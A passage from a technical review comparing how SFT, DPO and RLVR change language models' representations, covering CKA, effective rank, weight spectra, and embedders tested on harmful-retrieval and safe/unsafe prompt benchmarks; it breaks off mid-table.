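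A more basic limitation is that CKA does not measure behaviour. In *PRISM*, RLVR raised the share of mathematics problems that Llama 3.1 solved from 43% to 65%, while CKA stayed above 0.999. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) helps explain how this can happen. It follows a model through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states into many separate features. Most of the change was in about ten features, many of them related to formatting and the structure of reasoning, and it was largest in the late layers. A change in so few features can greatly affect the model's answers but have little effect on CKA, which compares the overall shape of the hidden states.

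Conversely, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models that were trained to have low CKA with each other, with almost no change in their predictions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that adding enough irrelevant noise also lowers CKA between otherwise identical representations. A fall in CKA after SFT is therefore evidence that hidden states changed, but showing that the model lost anything requires a behavioural test or a refitted probe.

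### How the choice of texts affects the result

The measured similarity between a model before and after training can depend heavily on the texts used. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared Google's Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version, using the last token's hidden state at each layer to find each text's ten nearest neighbours. On 2,048 pages of web text, the two models had similar neighbours at every depth. On prompts from IFEval, an instruction-following test, the neighbours were still similar in the early layers but much less so in the late ones.

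A researcher who used only web text would have concluded that post-training barely changed the model's representations. Wolfram and Schein suggest that the late layers may perform the functions that instruction tuning targets, or that Google may have trained only those layers. Google's post-training of Gemma 2 also included RLHF, so the comparison cannot show whether instruction examples or human preferences caused the difference.

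In *PRISM*, the measured effect of mid-training also depended on the text used. At the final layer of Granite-3.3, CKA between the base and mid-trained models was about 0.63 on school mathematics problems and 0.89 on Wikipedia. For Nemotron-H, CKA on the mathematics problems fell to 0.41 in one late layer. The largest change was not always on the texts closest to the training data. Llama 3.1 changed more on general web text, where CKA fell to 0.71, than on mathematics, where it fell to 0.78, so no single collection would have shown the largest change in all three models.

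High similarity on a given collection can also have a trivial cause. For one web page, Wolfram and Schein found that a layer of Llama-3.1-8B and a layer of Gemma-2-9B agreed on seven of the ten nearest neighbours. Many of these pages had little in common except a closing invitation to follow someone on Twitter. On random strings, the early and late layers of different models agreed because they matched strings by their last few characters. Since unrelated models can agree this often, a comparison of a model before and after training needs a baseline from two unrelated models as well as one from chance.

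The same concern applies to HRSA, where the probes used news articles and the main measures of shape used mathematical reasoning. A topic probe that still works on ProRL shows that RLVR left the directions for news topics intact, but a probe for something RLVR trains, such as whether a proof step is valid, might not transfer as well. An equivalent test for preference training would use prompts on which human judgements changed the model's answers, such as requests it learned to decline.

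## Measurements of how many dimensions the representations use

Linear CKA and neighbour overlap compare two models, while effective rank describes one model by measuring how many dimensions a set of its vectors actually uses. A model whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers could spread texts over 4,096 independent directions, but most of the variation usually lies along far fewer. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tracked effective rank through training. In the post-trained model it studied, effective rank rose during SFT and DPO and fell during RLVR.

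### RankMe and alpha-ReQ

Both of their measures start from the covariance matrix of the embeddings. Let $\mathbf{F}$ be a table with one row for each of $M$ texts and one column for each of $D$ dimensions, after subtracting each column's average. The covariance matrix is

$$\hat{\Sigma}=\frac{1}{M}\mathbf{F}^{\top}\mathbf{F}$$

Its eigenvectors are the principal directions of the embeddings, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one of them. The eigenvalues in order of size form the covariance spectrum. RankMe turns them into shares of the total variance and takes the exponential of the shares' entropy:

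$$p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j},\qquad \mathrm{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{D}p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

If four directions each account for 0.25 of the variation, the effective rank is 4. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 and the effective rank falls to about 2.56, because one direction accounts for most of the variation even though all four are in use.

Alpha-ReQ measures how quickly the spectrum falls off. In language models the eigenvalues roughly follow a power law:

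$$\lambda_i\propto i^{-\alpha}$$

A larger $\alpha$ means a steeper fall and usually a lower effective rank. For a perfect power law over 4,096 directions, $\alpha=1$ gives an effective rank of about 430 and $\alpha=2$ gives about 5.

Neither measure changes if training rotates all the vectors or multiplies them by a constant. Two models can also have the same effective rank but arrange texts differently. The number of texts matters too, because $M$ vectors can't vary along more than $M-1$ directions after centring. Li and colleagues say about 10,000 texts are needed.

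They used the last token's hidden state at the last layer, with the causal mask in place. These vectors are text embeddings made by last-token pooling, without any conversion. This is useful here because conversion also changes the spectrum. Nie and colleagues found that it usually shrinks the largest component of the embeddings.

### Collapse, expansion and compression in pre-training

To study pre-training, Li and colleagues used public checkpoints of OLMo-2 and of Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI released for research on training. The models had between 160 million and 12 billion parameters. They passed 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens through each checkpoint. The training loss fell almost continuously, but the effective rank fell, rose and fell again.

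| Phase | Effective rank | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, while the learning rate rises | Collapses | Wrote repetitive text unrelated to the prompt |
| Expansion ("entropy-seeking") | Grows two- to threefold | Came to match the statistics of short phrases in its training data |
| Compression ("compression-seeking") | Falls as variance concentrates in the leading directions | Improved sharply at answering factual questions |

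To measure how well a model had learned short phrases, the researchers compared its probabilities with those of an "∞-gram" model, a lookup table that finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. In 89% of cases that stretch was five tokens or shorter. The correlation between the two sets of probabilities peaked late in the expansion phase and then levelled off or fell slightly.

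Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly after that point. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to combine information over longer contexts. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both expansion and compression.

The sequence appeared in both families, at every size, and in the intermediate layers too. It may not end with compression, because OLMo-2-7B showed signs of further expansion late in training.

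Li and colleagues also reproduced the phases in a very small model with a linear feature extractor and a linear classifier. The model learned the common classes first, which expanded the space. By the time it learned the rare ones, it had no spare dimensions, so it encoded much of the new information along directions that were already strong. Compression appeared only when some classes were much more common than others and there were fewer dimensions than classes. Language models meet both conditions, since some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary has many more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions. Compression in the small model also required the cross-entropy loss used in next-token prediction, so this result doesn't explain why RLVR, which has a different objective, would compress representations.

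The phases and the abilities are linked only by a correlation over time. Across the checkpoints of six models, SciQ accuracy correlated with RankMe at between −0.62 and −0.89. Almost any quantity that drifts in one direction during pre-training would correlate with accuracy, and checkpoints from one run are not independent observations. SciQ accuracy also rose while effective rank was growing, so a lower effective rank is not in itself a sign of a better model.

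### SFT, DPO and RLVR in Tülu 3.1

The post-training results come from Tülu 3.1, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. Li and colleagues reran the first two stages with the published settings to obtain intermediate checkpoints. RankMe rose steadily during SFT and DPO, then fell steadily during RLVR.

They suggest that SFT expands the space because the model memorises individual examples, which would make it less robust on other data. To test this, they took checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B from different points in pre-training and fine-tuned each on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Checkpoints with more pre-training reached a lower loss on held-out examples from that dataset, but their loss on a different chat dataset levelled off or got slightly worse. Because the experiment varied the length of pre-training rather than how much SFT expanded the space,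 it leaves the explanation largely untested.

For RLVR, they compared effective rank with performance on AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems. The measure pass@$k$ is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. With $N=512$ samples per problem, of which $c$ are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{N-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{N}{k}$$

After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model had a better pass@16 than the DPO model it started from, but a worse pass@256. This can happen if, for example, a model solves each of two problems in 4 of 512 attempts before training, but afterwards solves one in half of its attempts and never solves the other.

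| | Average pass@16 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12% | 94% |
| After training | 50% | 50% |

Li and colleagues connect the two findings by proposing that RLVR concentrates the representations on directions that earn reward, so the model explores fewer kinds of solution. The results fit this account, but two measures falling together does not show that one causes the other. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that the loss of coverage depends on which problems the model trains on. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 512 steps on either easy or hard mathematics problems. Training on easy problems lowered pass@128 by 2 to 5 points on three benchmarks, while training on hard ones left it within about a point of the original. If concentrating the representations causes the loss, effective rank should fall more in the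 model trained on easy problems. Measuring effective rank in both models would test this directly.

### The link between DPO and contrastive learning

Li and colleagues offer a separate explanation for the expansion under DPO. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ to the same prompt $x$, the DPO loss can be written as

$$-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)=-\log\frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+e^{r_l}},\qquad r=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

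where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The right-hand side has the same form as the InfoNCE loss with a single negative: the chosen response plays the part of the matching passage and the rejected one the part of the wrong passage. Earlier work on images had found that contrastive learning raises effective rank as a network learns more features that tell positives from negatives. Li and colleagues argue that DPO could do the same.

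The analogy between DPO and InfoNCE is incomplete because the two losses score different things. InfoNCE scores are similarities between embeddings, so the loss acts directly on the vectors. DPO scores are changes in the log-probability of whole responses, and a model could raise one response's score above another's without spreading its hidden states over more directions. SFT also raised effective rank without using any negatives, while RLVR lowered it even though it usually favours correct answers over incorrect ones. Training one copy of a model with DPO and another with SFT on only the chosen responses would show whether the rejected responses affect effective rank.

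Whatever the mechanism, effective rank is one of the few measurements that distinguish a preference-training stage from the stages before and after it. In Tülu 3.1, DPO and RLVR moved effective rank in opposite directions, so results for RLVR cannot be assumed to hold for preference training.

### Directions that hold little variance

Li and colleagues also tested which directions a model needs to answer SciQ questions. They removed either the highest-variance directions or all the others.

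| Model | All directions | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.953 | 0.943 | 0.199 | 0.326 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

Each question has four options, so guessing would score 0.25. With only its top 10 directions, OLMo-2-7B's score fell from 0.970 to 0.155, and with the top 50 it was only slightly above guessing. Removing the top 10 lowered the score by less than half a point.

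Li and colleagues take this as support for measures that use the whole spectrum, since the top few directions do not contain enough information. The result is also a reason to interpret RankMe cautiously, since it weights directions by their variance. In the example with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, deleting the largest direction leaves three equal shares and raises the effective rank from 2.56 to 3, even though the vectors have lost a dimension. A change in RankMe therefore shows that the variance has been redistributed, but not whether the model gained or lost usable information.

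### How effective rank can fall while CKA stays high

A fall in effective rank under RLVR is compatible with the high linear CKA that Chan and colleagues and *PRISM* found between models before and after RLVR. A few large directions dominate CKA, while small directions have much more influence on the entropy used to compute effective rank.

Suppose the four shares change from 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, and every text keeps its relative position along each axis. Linear CKA is then

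$$\frac{0.7\times0.85+3\times0.1\times0.05}{\sqrt{0.7^2+3\times0.1^2}\,\sqrt{0.85^2+3\times0.05^2}}=\frac{0.610}{0.616}\approx0.99$$

but effective rank falls from 2.56 to 1.80, or by 30%.

CKA can be even higher with more dimensions. Suppose one direction has half of the variance and 500 others have 0.1% each, for an effective rank of 44.7. If training doubles the variance of 250 of the small directions and removes the other 250, effective rank falls to 31.6. CKA between the representations before and after training is still 0.999, about the level that *PRISM* reports for RLVR.

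These invented numbers show only that the findings can both be true. The studies also used different models and texts. Chan and colleagues compared mostly Qwen models using every token of long mathematical solutions, while Li and colleagues followed a Llama model using the final token of each text. Computing both measures on the same texts for Tülu 3.1 before and after RLVR would show whether the measures really diverge in this way.

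Such a comparison should cover several layers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that effective rank peaks in the middle layers and falls sharply towards the output. In OLMo2-13B, the normalised value is about 0.05 in the middle layers and below 0.01 at the end. The last layer, which Li and colleagues used to study post-training, feeds directly into the next-token prediction. A fall in effective rank there could mean that the model's predictions have become less varied, while the way its earlier layers represent the text has hardly changed.

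### Differences between repeated runs

Li and colleagues followed a single post-training lineage, so their curves can't show how much effective rank varies between runs of the same training with different random seeds. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) studied variation between such runs in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, using a different measure. They listed the 10,000 pairs of sparse autoencoder features that were most strongly active together in each model, then calculated how much two models' lists differed on a scale from 0 to 1.

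They trained Qwen3-1.7B several times with each method, mostly on function-calling data. The first column below gives the distance between the original model and its trained versions, and the second gives the distance between versions trained with the same method.

| Training | Original to trained model | Between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.057–0.062 | 0.034–0.038 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 |
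| RLVR with the GRPO algorithm, 100–300 steps | 0.034–0.039 | 0.035–0.039 |

Only SFT moved the model clearly further than repeated runs differed from each other. The DPO results were at the edge of that range, and the RLVR results were inside it. DPO and RLVR may still have had an effect, since distances of this size could hide a change that all the runs share. The DPO runs also used one-tenth the learning rate of the SFT runs.

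On the public Tülu 3 checkpoints, the distance was 0.33 for SFT, 0.20 for DPO, and 0.04 or 0.09 for RLVR, depending on the algorithm. SFT and DPO therefore account for most of the change in this lineage, but with one checkpoint for each stage, there is no way to tell how much of it would recur if the training were repeated. The two RLVR versions differed from each other by 0.10, more than either differed from the DPO model they both came from.

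Repeating the training enough times to test for an effect is expensive. Chen and colleagues prove that if a training stage has no effect beyond ordinary variation between runs, $k$ runs can give a p-value no lower than $1/(k+1)$, however large the measured difference. With four runs the lowest possible p-value is 0.2, and reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 takes 19 runs. The steady rise and fall of RankMe in Tülu 3.1 spans many successive checkpoints, so measurement noise is unlikely to explain it, but a second run of the same recipe could still follow a different trend.

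Training settings can also matter. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the effective rank of LoRA corrections during training on school mathematics problems. The rank fell under GRPO at every learning rate shown. Under SFT, it fell at small and large learning rates but rose at intermediate ones. Although the paper measured the rank of weights rather than embeddings, its results are a reason to doubt that SFT always expands a model's representations.

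### Spectra of the weights

Other researchers have looked for similar changes in the weights. A weight matrix's singular vectors are a set of input directions, and its singular values measure how strongly it amplifies each one. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues found that RLVR left the singular values nearly unchanged and rotated the leading directions only slightly, while SFT changed both much more. In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) compared 29 training stages and concluded that SFT and reinforcement learning both nearly preserve the singular values.

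Much of the disagreement comes from how the papers measure change. With $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ for the lists of singular values before and after training, Zhu and colleagues use the spectrum drift and Qi and colleagues rely mainly on the cosine:

$$\text{drift}=\frac{\lVert\sigma_1-\sigma_0\rVert}{\lVert\sigma_0\rVert},\qquad \text{cosine}=\frac{\sigma_0\cdot\sigma_1}{\lVert\sigma_0\rVert\,\lVert\sigma_1\rVert}$$

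The cosine cannot detect a uniform scaling of the singular values. If training multiplies every singular value by 1.08, the drift is 0.08 but the cosine is 1. Qi and colleagues note that the larger changes in their data are close to a uniform scaling.

Both papers include the Klear-Reasoner models, which were trained from Qwen3-8B-Base with SFT and then reinforcement learning. Qi and colleagues also measure the largest shift of any singular value in each matrix, as a percentage of that matrix's top singular value, and report the average over matrices. The stable rank in the last column is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value.

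| Stage | Size of the update relative to the weights | Largest singular-value shift | Cosine | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 29% | 8.63% | 0.99993 | 167.7 → 165.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.2% | 0.02% | 1.00000 | 165.2 → 165.2 |

The shift under SFT is more than 400 times as large as the one under reinforcement learning, which supports Zhu and colleagues. The SFT shift is still small compared with the top singular value, as Qi and colleagues emphasise. SFT also changed the weights far more overall, which explains part of the difference between the two shifts.

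Three entries in *GRRR* need checking. Qi and colleagues list Qwen3-14B as the starting point of two UniReason models, one trained with SFT and the other with reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues list Qwen3-14B-Base instead, and they found that 68.3% of the reinforcement-learning model's weights are identical to that base's, which is good evidence that they are right. If so, measuring the updates from the finished Qwen3-14B would mostly capture the difference between Qwen's own base and post-trained versions, and the two updates would look alike whatever the training method. That could explain why Qi and colleagues found them almost identical and concluded that the method hardly matters when data and computation are matched. The two papers also give different starting points for SkyRL-Agent, a web-research model trained with reinforcement learning. Without these three entries, every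 SFT stage in *GRRR* shifted the singular values more than every DPO or reinforcement-learning stage did.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether the changes in singular values matter for performance by removing them from each update and keeping the rest. In 24 of the 25 stages that had improved mathematics scores, the model stayed within 4.3 points of the fully trained version. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the SFT model in the main comparison by Chan and colleagues. Its average fell from 49.2 to 28.9, and it often got stuck reconsidering its answer without finishing. The model most often used to show what SFT does to representations may therefore be unusual.

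### Why weights and embeddings can change differently

In the studies of weights, DPO resembles reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues found that models trained with DPO and with SimPO, a related preference method, kept their singular values and leading directions nearly intact, and the three DPO stages in *GRRR* shifted the singular values by at most 0.03%. In the embeddings of Tülu 3.1, DPO instead behaved like SFT and raised effective rank. These findings are compatible because the spectrum of a layer's output depends on more than the singular values of its weights.

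If a layer's inputs have covariance $\Sigma_x$ and its weight matrix is $W$, its outputs have covariance

$$\Sigma_y=W\,\Sigma_x\,W^{\top}$$

Suppose $W$ has singular values 2 and 1, and the inputs vary along two directions with variances 1 and 4. If $W$ doubles the first direction and leaves the second unchanged, both output variances are 4 and the effective rank is 2. If training swaps the directions so that $W$ doubles the second, the output variances become 1 and 16 and the effective rank falls to 1.25, even though the singular values of $W$ are still 2 and 1. A real update rotates the directions far less, but small rotations in many layers can add up.

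All the singular values of $W$ can change without changing the effective rank of its outputs, for example when $W$ is multiplied by 1.08. The embeddings' spectrum also depends on the texts, which determine $\Sigma_x$, while the weights' spectrum does not.

The largest part of a weight update may not be the part that affects behaviour. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that most of the improvement in reasoning came from a single leading component of the RLVR weight update, while the remaining components made up almost all of the update's size and gave it a substantial effective rank.

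Nguyen and colleagues applied the measures from *The Path Not Taken* to hidden states instead of weights. For several Qwen models, they computed the spectrum drift of the activations and the average angle between their leading directions before and after training. Both were considerably smaller under RLVR than under SFT. This agrees with the high CKA under RLVR and is compatible with the fall in effective rank, because spectrum drift doesn't distinguish between variance spreading out and variance concentrating. Spectrum drift also rises when activations merely grow larger, which leaves RankMe unchanged. A study of post-training therefore needs to report effective rank on the same hidden states to show whether the number of dimensions in use went up or down.

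## Tests of whether the vectors carry refusals and other trained behaviour

An ordinary embedder represents the content of a text. A request for help with fraud gets a vector close to those of other texts about fraud, whether the underlying model would answer or refuse. Safety training changes the response but may leave the request's vector almost unchanged, so comparing ordinary embedders could miss its effects. Some researchers have therefore built an embedder that represents the model's likely response. Others have directly compared the hidden states of base and instruct models, using texts chosen to bring out a particular behaviour.

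### How LLM2Vec-Gen embeds a response

BehnamGhader and colleagues trained LLM2Vec-Gen on 160,000 questions from the Tülu instruction data. The language model writes its own answer to each question, which replaces the one in the dataset. A second embedder, the teacher, turns each of the model's answers into a vector. The teacher is normally the same language model after the unsupervised LLM2Vec conversion.

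The researchers then add ten new tokens to the model's vocabulary and append them to every question. The model processes the question and the ten tokens together. The last-layer hidden states of the ten tokens pass through two small trainable layers, and the average of the results is the embedding $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$. The alignment loss is the squared distance between this embedding and the teacher's embedding $\mathcal{E}(r)$ of the model's answer $r$:

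$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\lVert\mathcal{E}(r)-\hat{\mathbf{e}}\rVert^2$$

A second loss makes the vectors readable. A small trainable layer turns the ten hidden states into vectors $\mathbf{p}_1,\dots,\mathbf{p}_{10}$, which go back into the model as if they were ten ordinary input tokens. The model has to reproduce its answer from them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}=-\sum_{j}\log P(r_j\mid\mathbf{p}_1,\dots,\mathbf{p}_{10},r_1,\dots,r_{j-1})$$

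Training minimises the sum of the two losses. It changes only the ten tokens and the small layers, which for Qwen3-4B have 13 million trainable parameters, and the backbone stays frozen. The finished embedder processes a question in a single pass, without writing out the answer.

For a harmful request, the vector should predict a refusal. If training works as intended, the vector for "how do I commit fraud" should move away from instructions for fraud and towards an apology.

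### Harmful retrieval and reasoning

*Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval* (2025) introduced AdvBench-IR, which tests whether a search system finds harmful material in response to 520 harmful requests, on subjects such as cybercrime and chemical weapons. The 1,796 passages to search include harmful texts written by language models and harmless ones from Wikipedia. BehnamGhader and colleagues report top-5 accuracy, the share of requests for which the right passage is among the first five results. Lower scores are therefore safer, whereas on BRIGHT higher scores are better.

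| Backbone | AdvBench-IR: LLM2Vec | AdvBench-IR: LLM2Vec-Gen | BRIGHT: LLM2Vec | BRIGHT: LLM2Vec-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 31.5 | 25.2 | 10.8 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.7 | 36.2 | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.8 | 42.5 | 15.7 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2 | 45.0 | 14.9 | 20.2 |

Harmful retrieval fell at every model size, but most of it remained. For Qwen3-8B, it fell by 9.2 points, or about 48 of the 520 requests, and the embedder still succeeded on 83% as many requests as before. The largest relative reduction, for Qwen3-1.7B, was less than a quarter.

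The scores also depend on how well an embedder searches. Qwen3-0.6B with ordinary LLM2Vec appears safer than Qwen3-8B with LLM2Vec-Gen, probably because the small model is worse at finding anything. Weaker search does not explain the drop for the 1.7B and 8B models, since LLM2Vec-Gen slightly improved their MTEB retrieval scores. LLM2Vec-Gen lowered Qwen3-4B's retrieval score by 1.3 points, so weaker search may explain part of that model's result.

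A miss on AdvBench-IR can also mean that the embedder returned a different harmful passage. *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval* separately reports how often retrievers select any harmful passage, relevant or not. That count would better measure whether LLM2Vec-Gen steers searches towards harmless text.

Larger models gained more on BRIGHT. The 36% gain for Qwen3-8B is partly due to a weak starting point, because ordinary LLM2Vec scored lower with this model than with Qwen3-4B. LLM2Vec-Gen would still be a useful way to study RLVR, which brought little or no gain in ordinary embedders. However, BehnamGhader and colleagues did not compare checkpoints from before and after RLVR.

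### Refusals decoded from the vectors

The model can turn the ten vectors back into text because of the reconstruction loss. For a request to create a video tutorial on committing fraud, the Qwen3-8B version produced an apology and an explanation that such tutorials are illegal. Applying the logit lens to the hidden states of the ten tokens gave words such as "illegal", "laws", "fraud" and "committing".

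The decoded refusal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model that reads the vectors has itself had safety training and might refuse even if the vectors contained only the request. BehnamGhader and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue against it using the logit lens. However, among the words the lens produces, "fraud" and "committing" repeat the request, and "illegal" is closely related to it. Vectors from ordinary embedders also point to related words that are not in the text, so these words could appear even if the vectors did not encode a refusal.

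LatentLens, a method that finds the stored hidden states most similar to those of the ten tokens, gives better evidence. Each stored state comes from a token in some passage. BehnamGhader and colleagues built the store from 150,000 of the model's answers, together with the test questions and their answers. For a request to write code that steals information from a website, one match was a refusal to explain how to make methamphetamine. The two subjects have little in common, so the match probably reflects the refusal. However, the researchers show only two selected passages for each question. The store also contained far more answers than questions, which alone made a match with an answer more likely.

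One test of how often decoding works used the Qwen3-4B version to decode 100 questions from three datasets, and GPT-4.1 mini to check whether each result was a valid continuation of the question. Between 81% and 83% were valid, depending on the dataset. Without the reconstruction loss, at most 1% were valid, and one question about artificial intelligence produced a problem about pairs of numbers.

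A decoded vector can give a valid continuation that is still wrong. For a question about which streaming service made a series from the film *Snatch*, the 4B version's vector decoded to a sentence about *Doctor Who* and the 8B version's to a passage about *The Sopranos*. Both vectors contained the general subject of television but not the answer.

Decoding can also fail when the embedding is good. The version trained without the reconstruction loss produced nonsense when decoded, but it scored 67.5 on a ten-task subset of MTEB, almost the same as the full method's 67.9. Nor does a decoded refusal establish that the embedding itself retains the refusal, because decoding uses ten separate vectors, whereas search uses their average after a further layer.

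### Whether the backbone's safety training is the cause

BehnamGhader and colleagues conclude that their embedders inherit the backbone's safety training. Testing this requires a backbone without safety training, but all of theirs were post-trained. Their main comparison changes the embedding method and keeps the backbone the same.

The instructions on AdvBench-IR also differ, since LLM2Vec-Gen is asked to generate a relevant document and ordinary embedders are asked to retrieve one. A safety-trained model may react differently to the two requests. BehnamGhader and colleagues report that LLM2Vec-Gen still outperforms its teacher when both use the retrieval wording, so the wording does not explain its general advantage. Saying the same about harmful retrieval would require repeating this check on AdvBench-IR.

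An experiment in the paper's appendix comes closer to isolating the cause by keeping Qwen3-4B as the frozen backbone and changing which model wrote the training answers. When Qwen3-0.6B wrote them, the resulting embedders generally retrieved harmful passages more often, even more often than ordinary LLM2Vec did. The backbone's safety training was the same throughout, so the difference must have come from the answers.

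This result suggests that the ten tokens learn to predict refusals largely because the training answers contain them. Some models refuse some of the Tülu questions. For example, Llama-3.1-8B declined to write a monologue in favour of forcing people over 65 to retire, while Qwen3-8B wrote one after a disclaimer.

General benchmarks such as MTEB may not detect differences in how embedders handle harmful requests. When answers from Qwen3-8B replaced the model's own, the score on the ten-task subset fell only from 67.9 to 67.4. With answers from Gemini 3 Flash, it fell to 67.1.

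A matched comparison should therefore vary the backbone and the answers separately. One could have a base model and its post-trained version each write a set of answers, then train an embedder for each of the four combinations of backbone and answer set. If changing the backbone affects harmful retrieval when the answers stay the same, the frozen hidden states carry some effect of post-training. If only the answers matter, it would be simpler to read them directly than to embed them.

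The two backbones should also share a teacher, because vectors trained with separate teachers would belong to different spaces and the distance between them would mean little. BehnamGhader and colleagues found that the method also works with an outside teacher, the unsupervised version of BGE-M3, though it scored about 2 points lower on the ten-task subset. A shared teacher need not erase differences between the models' responses, because each vector would still be trained to represent its own model's answer.

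In another appendix, the researchers tested whether every harmful request gets the same generic refusal vector. They decoded 100 requests into refusals and embedded both the requests and the refusals with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The average cosine similarity was 0.519 among the requests and 0.377 among the refusals. The refusals were more varied because they named the activity the model was declining to help with.

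They also compared LLM2Vec-Gen's own vectors for all 520 requests with one another. The average similarity was 0.668 when the instruction asked for an answer and 0.613 when it asked the model to repeat the request. The vectors had not collapsed to a single point, which would give a similarity of 1. They were slightly more alike when the instruction asked for an answer, as expected if the refusals added something in common, but harmless questions might show the same increase. Running both instructions on harmless questions would test this.

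The variety of the refusals may also explain why so much harmful retrieval remains. A refusal that mentions fraud is still about fraud, so its vector can lie close to that of a guide to committing fraud.

### Safe and unsafe prompts in ordinary embedders

Ordinary embedders contain some information about safety even though they do not predict a response. *Safe-Embed* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 sentence encoders on pairs of prompts that look alike but differ in safety, such as asking how to gut a fish and asking how to gut a human. Two of the encoders were LLM2Vec models, the unsupervised Mistral version and the supervised Llama-3 version.

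Embedders differ in how similar they make any two texts, so the researchers rescaled each similarity using the average $\bar{c}$ for random pairs:

$$c_{\text{norm}}=\frac{c-\bar{c}}{1-\bar{c}}$$

For LLM2Vec-Mistral, the average $\bar{c}$ was 0.379, so a raw similarity of 0.8 becomes 0.68. For ST5-Base, a smaller encoder, $\bar{c}$ was 0.721, so the same raw similarity becomes 0.28.

The embedders did worst when safety depended on context or on the purpose of a question. Across the 11 models, the average rescaled similarity was 0.64 for pairs about history, such as why Hitler attacked Poland and why he was right to do so. It was 0.59 for pairs that differed in context, such as stealing a car in a video game and stealing one in real life. Pairs in which one prompt used a violent word figuratively were easier, at 0.36. LLM2Vec-Mistral did much better than average on context, at 0.43, but slightly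 worse on history.

In a second test, GPT-4 rewrote each of 939 unsafe prompts into five safe ones, and Kim and colleagues recorded the similarity between each original and its closest rewrite. LLM2Vec-Mistral had the lowest average similarity, 0.571, compared with 0.625 for LLM2Vec-Llama3. Kim and colleagues interpret lower similarity as greater knowledge of what separates safe from unsafe prompts.

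A low similarity might only mean that an embedder is sensitive to small changes in wording. The test has no pairs in which a small change leaves the question just as safe, such as changing "fish" to "chicken" in the question about gutting. The two LLM2Vec models also differ in backbone and contrastive training, and both backbones were already instruction-tuned, so comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of any training stage.

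Kim and colleagues also measured whether unsafe prompts of the same kind lie close together. For each prompt, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours shared its category of harm, out of 12 categories. LLM2Vec-Mistral was only about as good as ST5-Large, an encoder with 335 million parameters, and LLM2Vec-Llama3 did worse than the even smaller ST5-Base. So an embedder can separate a harmful prompt from its harmless rewrite without grouping harmful prompts well by type.

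The paired prompts would make a good test for LLM2Vec-Gen. If its vectors reflect the model's response, the vector for the question about the video game should lie near those for ordinary answers, and the vector for the question about a real car near those for refusals, even though the two questions share most of their words.

### Emotion categories in base and instruct models

The remaining comparisons use hidden states from unconverted models. This avoids the distortions of LLM2Vec conversion, but the results may not apply to converted embedders.

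Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, compared the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on texts about eight emotions. One set of 80 texts contained explicit emotion words. For another set, Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes that conveyed the emotion only through events, such as a table set for two with an urn at one place.

Linear probes found the emotional content about equally well in the base and instruct versions. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks examples, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It was at least 0.999 in every model for telling emotional scenes from neutral ones. For identifying the emotion, it was 0.988 in the base version of Llama-3-8B and 0.981 in the instruct version. The instruct version also scored slightly lower in the other two pairs. The models had evidently learned to represent these emotions before post-training.

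Keeman then asked whether texts with the same emotion form clusters, using the silhouette score. For each text, let $a$ be its average distance to texts in its own group and $b$ its average distance to those in the nearest other group:

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. The table shows the average score when texts are grouped by emotion and when they are grouped by the set they came from.

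| Model | By emotion: base → instruct | By text set: base → instruct |
|---|---|---|
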